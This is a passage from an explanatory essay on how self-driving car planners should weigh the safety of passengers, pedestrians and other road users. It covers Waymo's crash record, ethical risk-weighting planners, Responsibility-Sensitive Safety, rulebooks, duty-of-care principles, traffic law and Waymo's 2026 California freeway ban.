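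Waymo's researchers calculate the expected numbers from police records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymos drive most. They also assume that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, and raise the human figures to match. That assumption favours Waymo if drivers report collisions with pedestrians more reliably than other crashes. But without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction is still 89 per cent.

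An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. The reinsurer Swiss Re, in a study done with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

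Outsiders have checked parts of the record too. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 of the worst crashes from before the cars had reached 100 million miles. In the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which is a mechanical failure rather than a decision by the planner. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservations about the data, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

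The human average also includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Beating that average shows that replacing the average driver with a Waymo makes the street safer for pedestrians, which is what a city most needs to know, but it doesn't show how a Waymo compares with a sober driver who slows down near schools. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

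The record also doesn't show how much weight Waymo gives to people outside the car. A planner that considered only its passenger's interests would still avoid most collisions, because crashes delay and frighten passengers and cost the company money. And if pedestrians learn to wait for a car that never lets them go first, it will rarely hit anyone.

### Whether Waymos stop for people who are crossing

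Crash counts should be accompanied by a measure of how often the cars let people cross. Waymo's safety page has no figure for this, and outside tests are scarce and informal. At the end of 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried crossing in front of Waymos at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and filmed cars that drove on without stopping. He was only one person testing one crosswalk, and Waymo has since changed how its cars behave at crosswalks. The footage shows that the cars sometimes failed to yield, but not how they compared with human drivers on the same street.

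A fair test would be relatively cheap. Researchers could have the same people step up to the same crosswalks many times, in a set way, and record how often Waymos and ordinary cars stop. Zhang and colleagues produced a similar figure for human drivers in Ningbo.

The best-documented failures to yield involve school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymos. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

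Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to fix the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing happened after Waymo said every car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The violations were a small part of the cars' driving, and the reports mention no injuries. But the cars sometimes drove past school buses even though the law explicitly gives priority to children on foot and the buses signal this with flashing lights, so giving weight to pedestrian safety doesn't help if the planner misreads the situation.

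### Passengers and the drivers behind

Passengers matter too, and some are children or on their way to hospital. But putting pedestrians first mostly delays passengers by seconds rather than endangering them. Waymo's cautious driving has also benefited its passengers. Crashes that set off an airbag inside the Waymo happen at a rate 95 per cent lower than for human drivers, so the gains for pedestrians do not seem to have made passengers less safe.

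The passenger has a stronger complaint when the car can save only the passenger or the pedestrian. It seems fair that a human driver who speeds should bear the danger he creates, but a robotaxi passenger sets neither the speed nor the route. If the car creates the danger, the company is responsible, and the passenger is hardly more to blame than the pedestrian. That weakens the argument for driving him into a wall to spare someone who ran out. One of them may still be likely to suffer greater harm, but which one depends on the crash. The company's responsibility is a much better reason to make its cars slow down, since it can compensate passengers for a slower trip by lowering the fare.

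Hard braking creates a different problem, because drivers behind may not stop in time. Suppose a car doing 30 mph brakes fully for a pedestrian, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking just as hard. The second car hits the first at about 22 mph. That could injure several people, but belts, headrests and crumple zones make the crash far less dangerous for them than being hit at that speed would be for someone on foot.

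Waymo's figures show 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected from human drivers, a much smaller reduction than for crashes with pedestrians. So people behind a Waymo are no worse off than behind an average driver, although gentler braking might have made them safer still. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymos, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The published totals don't separate Waymos hit from behind from Waymos that ran into somebody else, so they can't show how much sudden braking contributes.

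If the vehicle behind is a motorcycle, its rider is nearly as exposed as the pedestrian in front. Both are outside the car, so a rule that puts people outside the car first doesn't determine which of them it should protect. Slowing down before the parked cars, while nobody is in the road yet, gives both of them more time.

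## The case for weighing every road user's risk

The pedestrian in front and the motorcyclist behind are both outside the car, so a car that protects one by endangering the other needs some way to compare their risks. It could estimate the risk to everyone nearby, including its passenger, and give no group priority in advance. The pedestrian would usually still get the most protection, but a motorcyclist in greater danger would get priority over her.

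Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a self-driving car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping further from the truck makes the passenger safer but puts the cyclist in more danger. Buyers' preference for protective cars gives carmakers a reason to do this, and a shift of a few inches would be hard to notice. If carmakers did this, one sign would be that crashes with trucks fell faster than other crashes.

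Adding up everyone's costs, as in the crossing example, already favours no party. But two paths with the same total can divide the risk very differently, and some researchers want planners to account for that.

### A planner with five principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the first full attempt to build this view into a planner. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. Like other planners, this one generates and scores candidate paths, but for each path, it also estimates the risk to each road user separately.

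Each risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate harm, the planner calculates how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed, then uses curves fitted to US crash records to convert that into the probability of a serious injury. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own curve, which assigns more harm to an equally abrupt change. The estimate leaves out property damage and people's age and sex. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side of a car did more harm only because that seat is occupied more often, so the team made the harm estimates equal for both sides.

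The planner first rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, provided a safer one is available. The car therefore stays behind a group of cyclists when overtaking is too dangerous, even if its passenger is late. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises risk.

The other four principles enter through the cost function. With the terms rearranged, the risk part of it is:

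$$\text{risk cost} = w_1 \times \text{average of } (1-r)R \;+\; w_2 \times \text{average gap in } R \;+\; w_3 \times H^{\gamma}$$

R is one person's risk, and each w is a weight.

- **Least total risk.** The planner averages everyone's risk, so a path that adds a little risk for one person and removes a lot for another scores well.
- **Equal risk.** It takes the difference in risk between every pair of road users and averages those differences.
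- **Protecting the worst off.** H is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer on the path, however unlikely. The exponent γ shrinks this term to roughly the size of the others.
- **Responsibility.** The number r says how far a person is responsible for the danger. Someone with an r of 0.3 has only 70 per cent of her risk counted in the average.

A road user can become responsible by breaking a traffic rule or by being the one behind in a rear-end crash. Motor vehicles also get a small responsibility value, r, because of their mass, however well they are driven. r must stay below 1, because at 1 the average would ignore that person's risk, and above 1 the planner would be rewarded for increasing it.

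### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with two others. A selfish one minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one did not account for risk. Because most risks were close to zero, the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users.

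The ethical planner kept its own car's risk about as low as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk. It shifted some risk from them to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose.

The simulated crashes are less encouraging, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues think the crashes broadly confirm the result, and attribute the similarity to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but we still need evidence that fewer people get hurt when a planner does better on its own risk estimates.

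The tests also left out the responsibility principle. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted, so only the self-driving car could act to avoid a collision. The team's university, TUM (2023), planned to test the software in road traffic with the research vehicle EDGAR.

### Three rules, three ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a one-way street with lorries parked along the far side. It can pass close at normal speed, swing wide and risk clipping a lorry, or pass close but slowly. Passing slowly would make a collision less harmful, but it gives a wobbling cyclist more time to drift into the car. The numbers below are invented. Collisions and risks are per million passes.

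| | Close | Wide | Close and slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: collisions × harm | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 |
| Passenger: collisions × harm | 0 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 0 |
| Total risk | **6** | 7 | 8 |
| Gap between the two | 6 | **1** | 8 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.2** |

Under the least-total rule, the car passes close to the cyclist and leaves her with all the risk. Under the equal-risk rule, it passes wide. Under the worst-off rule, as Geisslinger and colleagues define it, the car passes slowly, although that gives the cyclist her highest risk of the three options. If "worst off" meant the person with the highest risk instead of the greatest possible harm, the car would also pass wide under this rule, because passing wide keeps everyone's risk at or below 4. If the car is empty, there is no passenger risk to count, and the car passes wide even under the least-total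 rule.

Geisslinger gives examples of each rule going wrong on its own. Under the equal-risk rule, it is better for two people to be certain to suffer the greatest possible harm than for just one of them to face a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury. Under the worst-off rule, certain injuries of 0.6 and 0.5 are better than a 50 per cent chance of 1.0 for each person. He presents this as a fault, but if 1.0 means death, many people would choose the certain injuries.

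The economist John Harsanyi made a better objection to the worst-off rule in 1975. He pointed out that someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome could never cross a street, because a car might hit her. Geisslinger's simulations support Harsanyi's objection. Among planners that each followed a single rule, the one that used the worst-off rule produced the highest risks for its own car and for everyone else.

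*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the combined planner in the same journal. The planner takes some principles out of context, and they directly oppose each other in certain scenarios, according to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the objection. The worst-off rule does look out of context here, because Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society and did not mean it for small-scale decisions.

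The principles conflict, as the cyclist example shows. Geisslinger sees this as a reason to combine them, so that each limits the excesses of the others. A weighted sum always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the weights, which the principles don't determine.

Even equal weights are harder to set than they sound. In the cyclist example, the risks are a few millionths while the worst harms are tenths, so it takes a large exponent to bring the harms down to the scale of the risks. An exponent of 24 does this for the close pass, turning its harm of 0.6 into about 5 millionths. But it turns the wide pass's 0.8 into about 4,700 millionths, which rules out passing wide whatever the other terms are. With equal weights and nobody held responsible, the planner then passes slowly, which both the least-total and equal-risk rules rank last.

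To find better weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which participants chose between pairs of options that exposed two strangers to different probabilities and degrees of harm. From 247 usable responses, he calculated average weights of 53.5 per cent for minimising total risk, 34.7 per cent for protecting the worst off and 11.7 per cent for equalising risk. Individual answers varied widely, and most participants were men in their twenties, largely from Germany. The survey shows that such weights can be measured, but its results fall far short of the social consensus that Geisslinger and colleagues think should set them.

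### Risk from the other person's side

The 2022 planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this overlooks how two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A cyclist would suffer far more in a collision than the car's passenger, and may not have seen the car. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may be in little danger by its own estimate, while the other driver does not know it is coming.

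Their planner balances progress along the route against one of three risk costs. The self-regarding cost averages the risks that nearby road users pose to the car. The other-regarding cost averages the risks that the car poses to them, given how well they can predict its movements. The collective cost is the average of the two:

$$\text{collective cost} = \frac{\text{self-regarding cost} + \text{other-regarding cost}}{2}$$

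The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of a US highway. Each scenario needed seven runs, one for the self-regarding car and three for each of the other two versions. Across those three runs, other road users found the car easy, moderately hard or very hard to predict.

Compared with the self-regarding car, the collective car took 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk and cut every other road user's risk by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The percentages have different baselines, so they don't show on their own that the exchange was worthwhile, but total risk was also equal or lower in every comparison. The collective car had an advantage on that measure, since the researchers calculated total risk with the same formula that its planner minimises. The more useful finding is that a modest increase in the car's own risk allowed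 a fairly large reduction in the risk to others.

The car that considered only other people's risk did worst in total. It took on a lot of risk itself, but it did not consistently make others much safer than the collective car did. Most of what protects a passenger from a collision also protects the other party, so ignoring the passenger does little to make others safer.

The merging scenarios suggest that a car can misjudge risk if it ignores its own uncertainty about where other cars will go. The other-regarding car left this uncertainty out of its risk calculation. When other drivers could easily predict what it would do, its planner estimated little risk to them. It then travelled further than any other version and came closest to other cars, at 7.8 metres on average compared with 9.3 for the self-regarding car.

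Treating the two viewpoints as separate risks has a weakness, because any collision involves both parties, though the harm to each may differ. If the car is wrong about where a cyclist is heading, she is in danger even if she can see the car clearly. Her knowledge still matters, because she can't avoid a car she doesn't expect, but it accounts for only part of her risk.

The collective car can also drive assertively. When other drivers can easily predict what it will do, the estimated risk stays close to their vehicles, which leaves the planner more room. In one merging scenario, the car sped up and took a narrow gap between two other cars. When their drivers found it harder to predict, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them.

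The collective car saved little time. In the merging scenarios, it covered 94.2 metres on average when it was easy to predict, compared with 92.6 for the self-regarding car. Waymo's Margines said that assertive driving makes a car more predictable, but here a car may be assertive only if others can already predict it.

All of this happened in a simulation where the other road users never reacted to the car. A real driver might brake to let it in, or close the gap. The researchers also set by hand how well others could predict the car, because models for estimating this are still at an early stage. They used the same level for everyone in a scenario, so they never tested the situation that motivates the paper, in which one driver can see the car and another can't. The simulations also left out the cyclist, who appears only in an illustration.

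### When one side creates the risk

Goodall wrote that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. Planners that add up risk account for vulnerability through their estimates of harm, but not for whether somebody chose the risk. (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, judge movements by several people's reasons instead of by risk alone.)

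In the cyclist example, a car following the least-total rule passes close because that gives a total of 6 instead of 7. But the cyclist then bears all the risk and the passenger gets all the benefit. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses treats different people as if they were one person. Somebody can reasonably take a risk for her own benefit, but it doesn't follow that a car may impose that risk on a cyclist for someone else's benefit.

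Harsanyi's work suggests a reply in which, as in Rawls's original position, people choose without knowing their own place. Someone with an equal chance of being the cyclist or the passenger has an expected risk of 3 in a million if the car passes close and 3.5 in a million if it passes wide, so she should prefer the close pass. But someone who always cycles doesn't have an equal chance of being the passenger.

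The responsibility term could correct the sum by discounting the passenger's risk, since the car brings most of the danger. In the example, any discount above 25 per cent means the car passes wide under the least-total rule. Geisslinger and colleagues already give motor vehicles a small discount of this kind, though they don't say how large it should be.

In a robotaxi, though, the discount applies to the passenger, not to the company that controls the car. Discounting the risk of people who break traffic rules is even harder to defend, because a child who runs into the road might then get less protection than an adult who crosses correctly. Geisslinger and colleagues admit their planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing mortal danger.

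Consent is a better reason to move some risk to the passenger. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) surveyed a representative sample of Germans about how self-driving cars should behave in everyday traffic, and found them willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. These respondents were more generous than the people Bonnefon and colleagues asked about buying a car, perhaps because an everyday manoeuvre involves a small risk rather than sacrificing the passenger's life. A company can't ask cyclists to consent to risk the way it can ask passengers, because it could tell its customers before they book that its cars accept slightly more risk to protect people outside, and anyone who objected could travel another way.

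## The case for shared rules and a duty of care

Some engineers and lawyers think a self-driving car should follow rules that all road users know, instead of weighing everyone's interests anew in each encounter. Above all, they say, it should meet its duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. A cyclist can't find out how the software in the car behind her weighs the risk to her, so she has to rely on shared rules, such as the one requiring drivers to leave enough room when they pass.

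Conventions help in both Chicken and Leader because each side knows what to expect. Rules also give the cyclist grounds for complaint, since if a car passes too close, she can point to the distance it should have kept. If the car used a planner that weighs risks instead, it could pass just as close and the total risk could still be defensible.

### Five rules and a following distance

The best-known proposal comes from Mobileye, the driving-software supplier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn the duty of care into formulas they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It has five rules:

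1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move in front of them.
3. "Right of way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

RSS aims only to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. No car can avoid every crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it.

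For the first rule, the car behind prepares for the worst that it can reasonably expect. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind is still speeding up when that happens. With simpler symbols, the distance it must keep is:

$$d = v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v_r + at)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

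Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at up to 2 metres per second squared (a) in that time, and then brakes at 5 or more (b). The front car brakes at up to 8 (B). With these illustrative values, the rear car must stay at least 17.3 metres behind.

If B is 10 instead of 8, the minimum distance grows to 19.7 metres. A lane of 4.5-metre cars, all keeping exactly that distance, then carries about 2,070 cars an hour instead of 2,290. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping dead, it would need 29.4 metres, and the lane would carry fewer than 1,500 cars an hour. Choosing B therefore means trading safety against traffic flow, much as choosing a weight does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and want regulators to set the values.

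They also prove that if every car follows the rules, no cars collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the following-distance part with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. But the proof relies on assumptions, such as that the front car never brakes harder than B. If it does, the rear car may hit it.

Under the third rule, a driver who has priority at a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if he has room to. The same applies to pedestrians. Suppose a car with a green light approaches a zebra crossing at 50 km/h while a woman waits at a red signal. The car may keep its speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. With the values above, it needs 29.4 metres to stop. If she steps out 35 metres ahead, the car must stop for her, but if she steps out 20 metres ahead and it hits her, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

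On a typical residential street, the pedestrian has priority, but in one of the paper's examples a car there only has to be able to stop half a metre short of someone standing in the road. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if it could lead to a collision, so it offers little to someone like Schreiber, whom the Waymo startled but did not touch.

### Ranking the rules

Rules can conflict, so a planner needs an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on cars at nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule scores how badly a movement breaks it, and a rulebook ranks the rules. In a fully ranked rulebook, the planner picks the movement that breaks the top rule least and uses the next rule only to settle ties.

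Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is empty. The car can squeeze past in its own lane, cross the line to pass, or wait. The numbers are invented, except for the 1.5 metres of clearance, which is the Highway Code's minimum.

| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 1.5 m of clearance | 0.9 m short | **0** | **0** |
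| Stay in lane | **0** | 1.2 m over | **0** |
| Avoid delay | **0** | **0** | 22 s |

Suppose a self-driving car behind a cyclist has three rules: leave the cyclist enough clearance, avoid delay and stay in its lane. If clearance ranks first, the car crosses the centre line to pass when delay ranks second, and waits when the lane ranks second. If the lane ranks first and delay second, it squeezes past the cyclist. Each of these movements results from two of the six possible rankings, so whoever ranks the rules decides whether the car compromises the cyclist's safety, the passenger's time or the lane rule.

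Censi and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they planned a route past a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when they ranked clearance above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when they reversed the order.

A strict ranking that always puts clearance before delay would also make the car follow the cyclist for an hour rather than pass her at 1.49 metres. Engineers can make the ranking less strict by giving two rules equal rank and adding their scores, but then they have to choose weights again.

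Another of the team's tests shows how a planner's priorities can also serve the company. The planner's data showed two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was correctly in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane, even though it would crash at a higher speed. This ranking protects a driver who did nothing wrong, but it also protects the company from a claim for damages, and it would be the same whichever reason the engineers had.

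The company's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They put human safety first but considered the order of the other groups of rules open for discussion, and they thought the public rather than engineers should settle the most important priorities.

### What the duty of care already settles

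Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and his collaborators at Ford think the public has already largely decided whom a self-driving car should serve, through a century of traffic law. Gerdes told Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, that the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of whether a self-driving car could ever be right to break it.

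*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues, 2022) answers that the traffic code is only part of the law. Judges have long dealt with drivers who broke a rule for a good reason. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), a Texas court explained that a driver commits no offence if he sensibly leaves his lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from hers. More generally, the defence of necessity can excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent a greater and imminent harm, if he had no reasonable lawful alternative.

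From this they derive a short ranked list:

1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It breaks the traffic code only when it has no other way to avoid an imminent collision.
3. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses movements that help itself or others make progress without unreasonable risk.

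Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car on a road with a double yellow line, and the car is too close to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line to avoid her. If someone is coming the other way, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit her.

The duty of care settles crash dilemmas without anyone having to compare the worth of lives, and it keeps uninvolved people out of danger. But it can be very harsh on pedestrians. It entitles each road user to a minimum distance that the car may not breach. If the car could save a pedestrian's life only by swerving close enough to frighten an oncoming driver, without hitting him, it would have to hit the pedestrian, whereas a planner that weighed everyone's risk would swerve.

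D'Amato and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that too large a minimum distance removes escape routes, and they think the RSS following distance is well above what the law requires. But the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for US state traffic laws, requires only a "reasonable and prudent" following distance. Engineers still have to turn such wording into metres, and in doing so they decide how much to disturb a bystander to save a pedestrian.

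The list works well for some everyday problems. A car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and cross the centre line when it is safe, so Waymo's cars would be allowed to go round delivery trucks as they do now. For a slow cyclist, the rule depends on the local code. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white centre line to overtake a cyclist doing 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A law-abiding car would therefore overtake a cyclist riding at 9 mph but stay behind one riding at 12 mph. Everyone can look up this threshold and campaign to change it, even if it looks arbitrary.

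D'Amato and colleagues admit that strict obedience may slow cars down. If developers think a rule is pointless, they should take it up with regulators rather than decide for themselves which laws to follow. By that standard, a setting that lets owners exceed the speed limit can't be justified, even if many drivers want it.

The paper claims to offer an answer with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". That claim is mostly fair for crashes but too strong for ordinary driving, because the third principle lets the car favour either its own progress or other people's, with no rule for choosing between them.

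### The law in late 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Existing law uses similar wording, under which a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

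This is a stricter test than beating the average driver, so Waymo's favourable crash record would be useful evidence under the Act but would not be enough to show that its cars pass.

A United Nations forum writes vehicle regulations that many countries apply, though the United States does not. Its Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. Such a car must not cause any crash that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must also avoid any other crash if it can do so safely without causing another, which is nearly the same as the fifth rule of RSS. The regulation also sets minimum following distances at low speeds. At 50 km/h the minimum is 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres, somewhat more than in the worked example above. In January 2026 one of the forum's working parties approved a draft regulation for driverless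 cars more generally, which also uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard.

California has struggled with whom to punish when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had no driver to ticket. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, lets an officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer, which passes it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict a company's permit, which can cost the company far more than a ticket.

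### A model of a careful driver

Applying a standard such as "careful and competent" requires working out what a careful driver would have done in a particular emergency. Waymo (2026) offers a computer model for this, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology and uses to judge how well its own cars avoid crashes. *Nature Communications* published the research.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the approach. Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience that people constantly predict what they will perceive, and act to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The model adds two mechanisms from research on how people react to sudden events.

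The first is looming, the way an object appears to grow as it gets closer. If a driver closes on a 1.8-metre-wide car at 10 metres per second, its image widens by 0.4 degrees a second when it is 50 metres away and four times as fast at 25 metres. The second is evidence accumulation: the driver responds only after enough signs of danger have built up. The model's reaction time therefore gets shorter as the cue becomes more obvious, whereas the earlier braking calculations used a fixed one.

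The researchers designed the model to reproduce which manoeuvre people choose, when they react and how often they crash, and they tested it in three very different scenarios. It describes what drivers do, which doesn't settle what they ought to do. An accurate model of an average driver would include that driver's lapses, so someone must decide which drivers are careful enough to imitate. Waymo and its partners made that decision here, and Waymo also builds the cars judged against the model.

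The model also covers only part of careful driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which compares Waymo's cars with another model of a sober, attentive driver, distinguishes staying out of dangerous situations from responding well once in one. Its comparison concerns the second skill, as the Reference Driver does. In Santa Monica, approaching the queue of school cars 2 mph slower might have mattered as much as the Waymo's quick braking. A jury deciding whether a driver took reasonable care would consider his approach speed, but a regulator relying only on collision avoidance models would miss it.

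The approach could probably cover more situations. The Delft paper builds on earlier work with active inference that dealt with drivers who face hidden hazards, so a later model might also estimate how fast a careful person drives past parked cars.

### School buses, road works and a police slowdown

Several of Waymo's failures show that a rule depends on the car recognising when it applies. In September 2025 one of its cars drove round a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop signs out, leading to a federal investigation. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this an "edge case", a rare situation that designers find hard to anticipate.

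School buses are common, and the laws on them are among the most explicit in traffic law. D'Amato and colleagues' list would require the car to stop, as would any sensible rulebook. Yet school districts in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations by self-driving cars.

The rule was less explicit on 6 November 2026, when a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, usually because of a hazard ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

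The five rules of RSS don't mention police, so a car could overtake a traffic break without violating any of them if it kept a safe distance on every side. Traffic law covers this case better because drivers must obey an officer's directions, but the car has to recognize that an officer weaving a patrol car slowly across the road is giving such a direction. Most human drivers recognize this from the flashing lights and from everyone else hanging back. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that William Riggs, the professor who had noticed Waymo's new assertiveness, told a local television station that automated cars often can't understand context.

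Waymo's cars had been having trouble with road works for months. In May, one drove through a freeway construction zone with a couple on board while police chased it. One passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled telling his fiancée, "We're dead," according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It later resumed the rides. On 5 November, the day before the traffic break, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame.

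On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Within days it had filed two more safety recalls, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the state's freeways.

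Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it has often cited its low overall rate of injury crashes. But people repairing a closed lane work with their backs to traffic because they trust drivers to stay out. They are no safer because the same cars hit fewer cyclists in San Francisco, though that record might persuade someone who cares only about total risk. The DMV was right to treat repeated entries into closed lanes as a serious failure before anyone got hurt, particularly since an earlier fix had not worked.

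These failures seem to have served no one's interests. Slade thought he was going to die, the workers were in danger, and Waymo lost access to the freeways. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that losing freeway access would hurt the company's airport business most.

But the ban still lets robotaxis reach San Francisco airport on ordinary streets, where people walk and cycle, so a rule that protects construction workers may move some risk to pedestrians. The added danger is probably small, given Waymo's record around pedestrians, but the DMV's statement covered only the freeways.

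### Whom the rules favour

Whoever writes the rules still has to choose between parties. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS forbids aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, but rejected it because such a car would block traffic. They were probably right, but their choice favours traffic over the driver who has to brake.

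They make a similar choice about roads with pavements, where a car may assume that no one will suddenly run out. This lets traffic flow at normal speed, but people on the pavement bear the risk if the assumption is wrong.

Rules can make the choice public and the same for everyone. A company can change a weight in its software overnight, and in some cars a passenger can ask for a faster ride. If a regulator sets the expected braking rate at 8 instead of 10, carmakers, cyclists and road planners can argue about it beforehand, and a court can check afterwards whether a car complied.

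But a company can rank its own rules and keep them as private as the weights in a cost function, so that a cyclist still can't know how its cars will treat her. Censi and colleagues note that the examples in their paper are not the exact specification in nuTonomy's cars.

A car that follows public rules also adopts the priorities lawmakers have chosen. Britain and much of the United States differ on whether a driver should give way to a pedestrian waiting to cross at a junction, so a car that followed local rules would stop for her in Leeds but could drive past her in Austin.

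## Whether driving among people is a contest or a joint task

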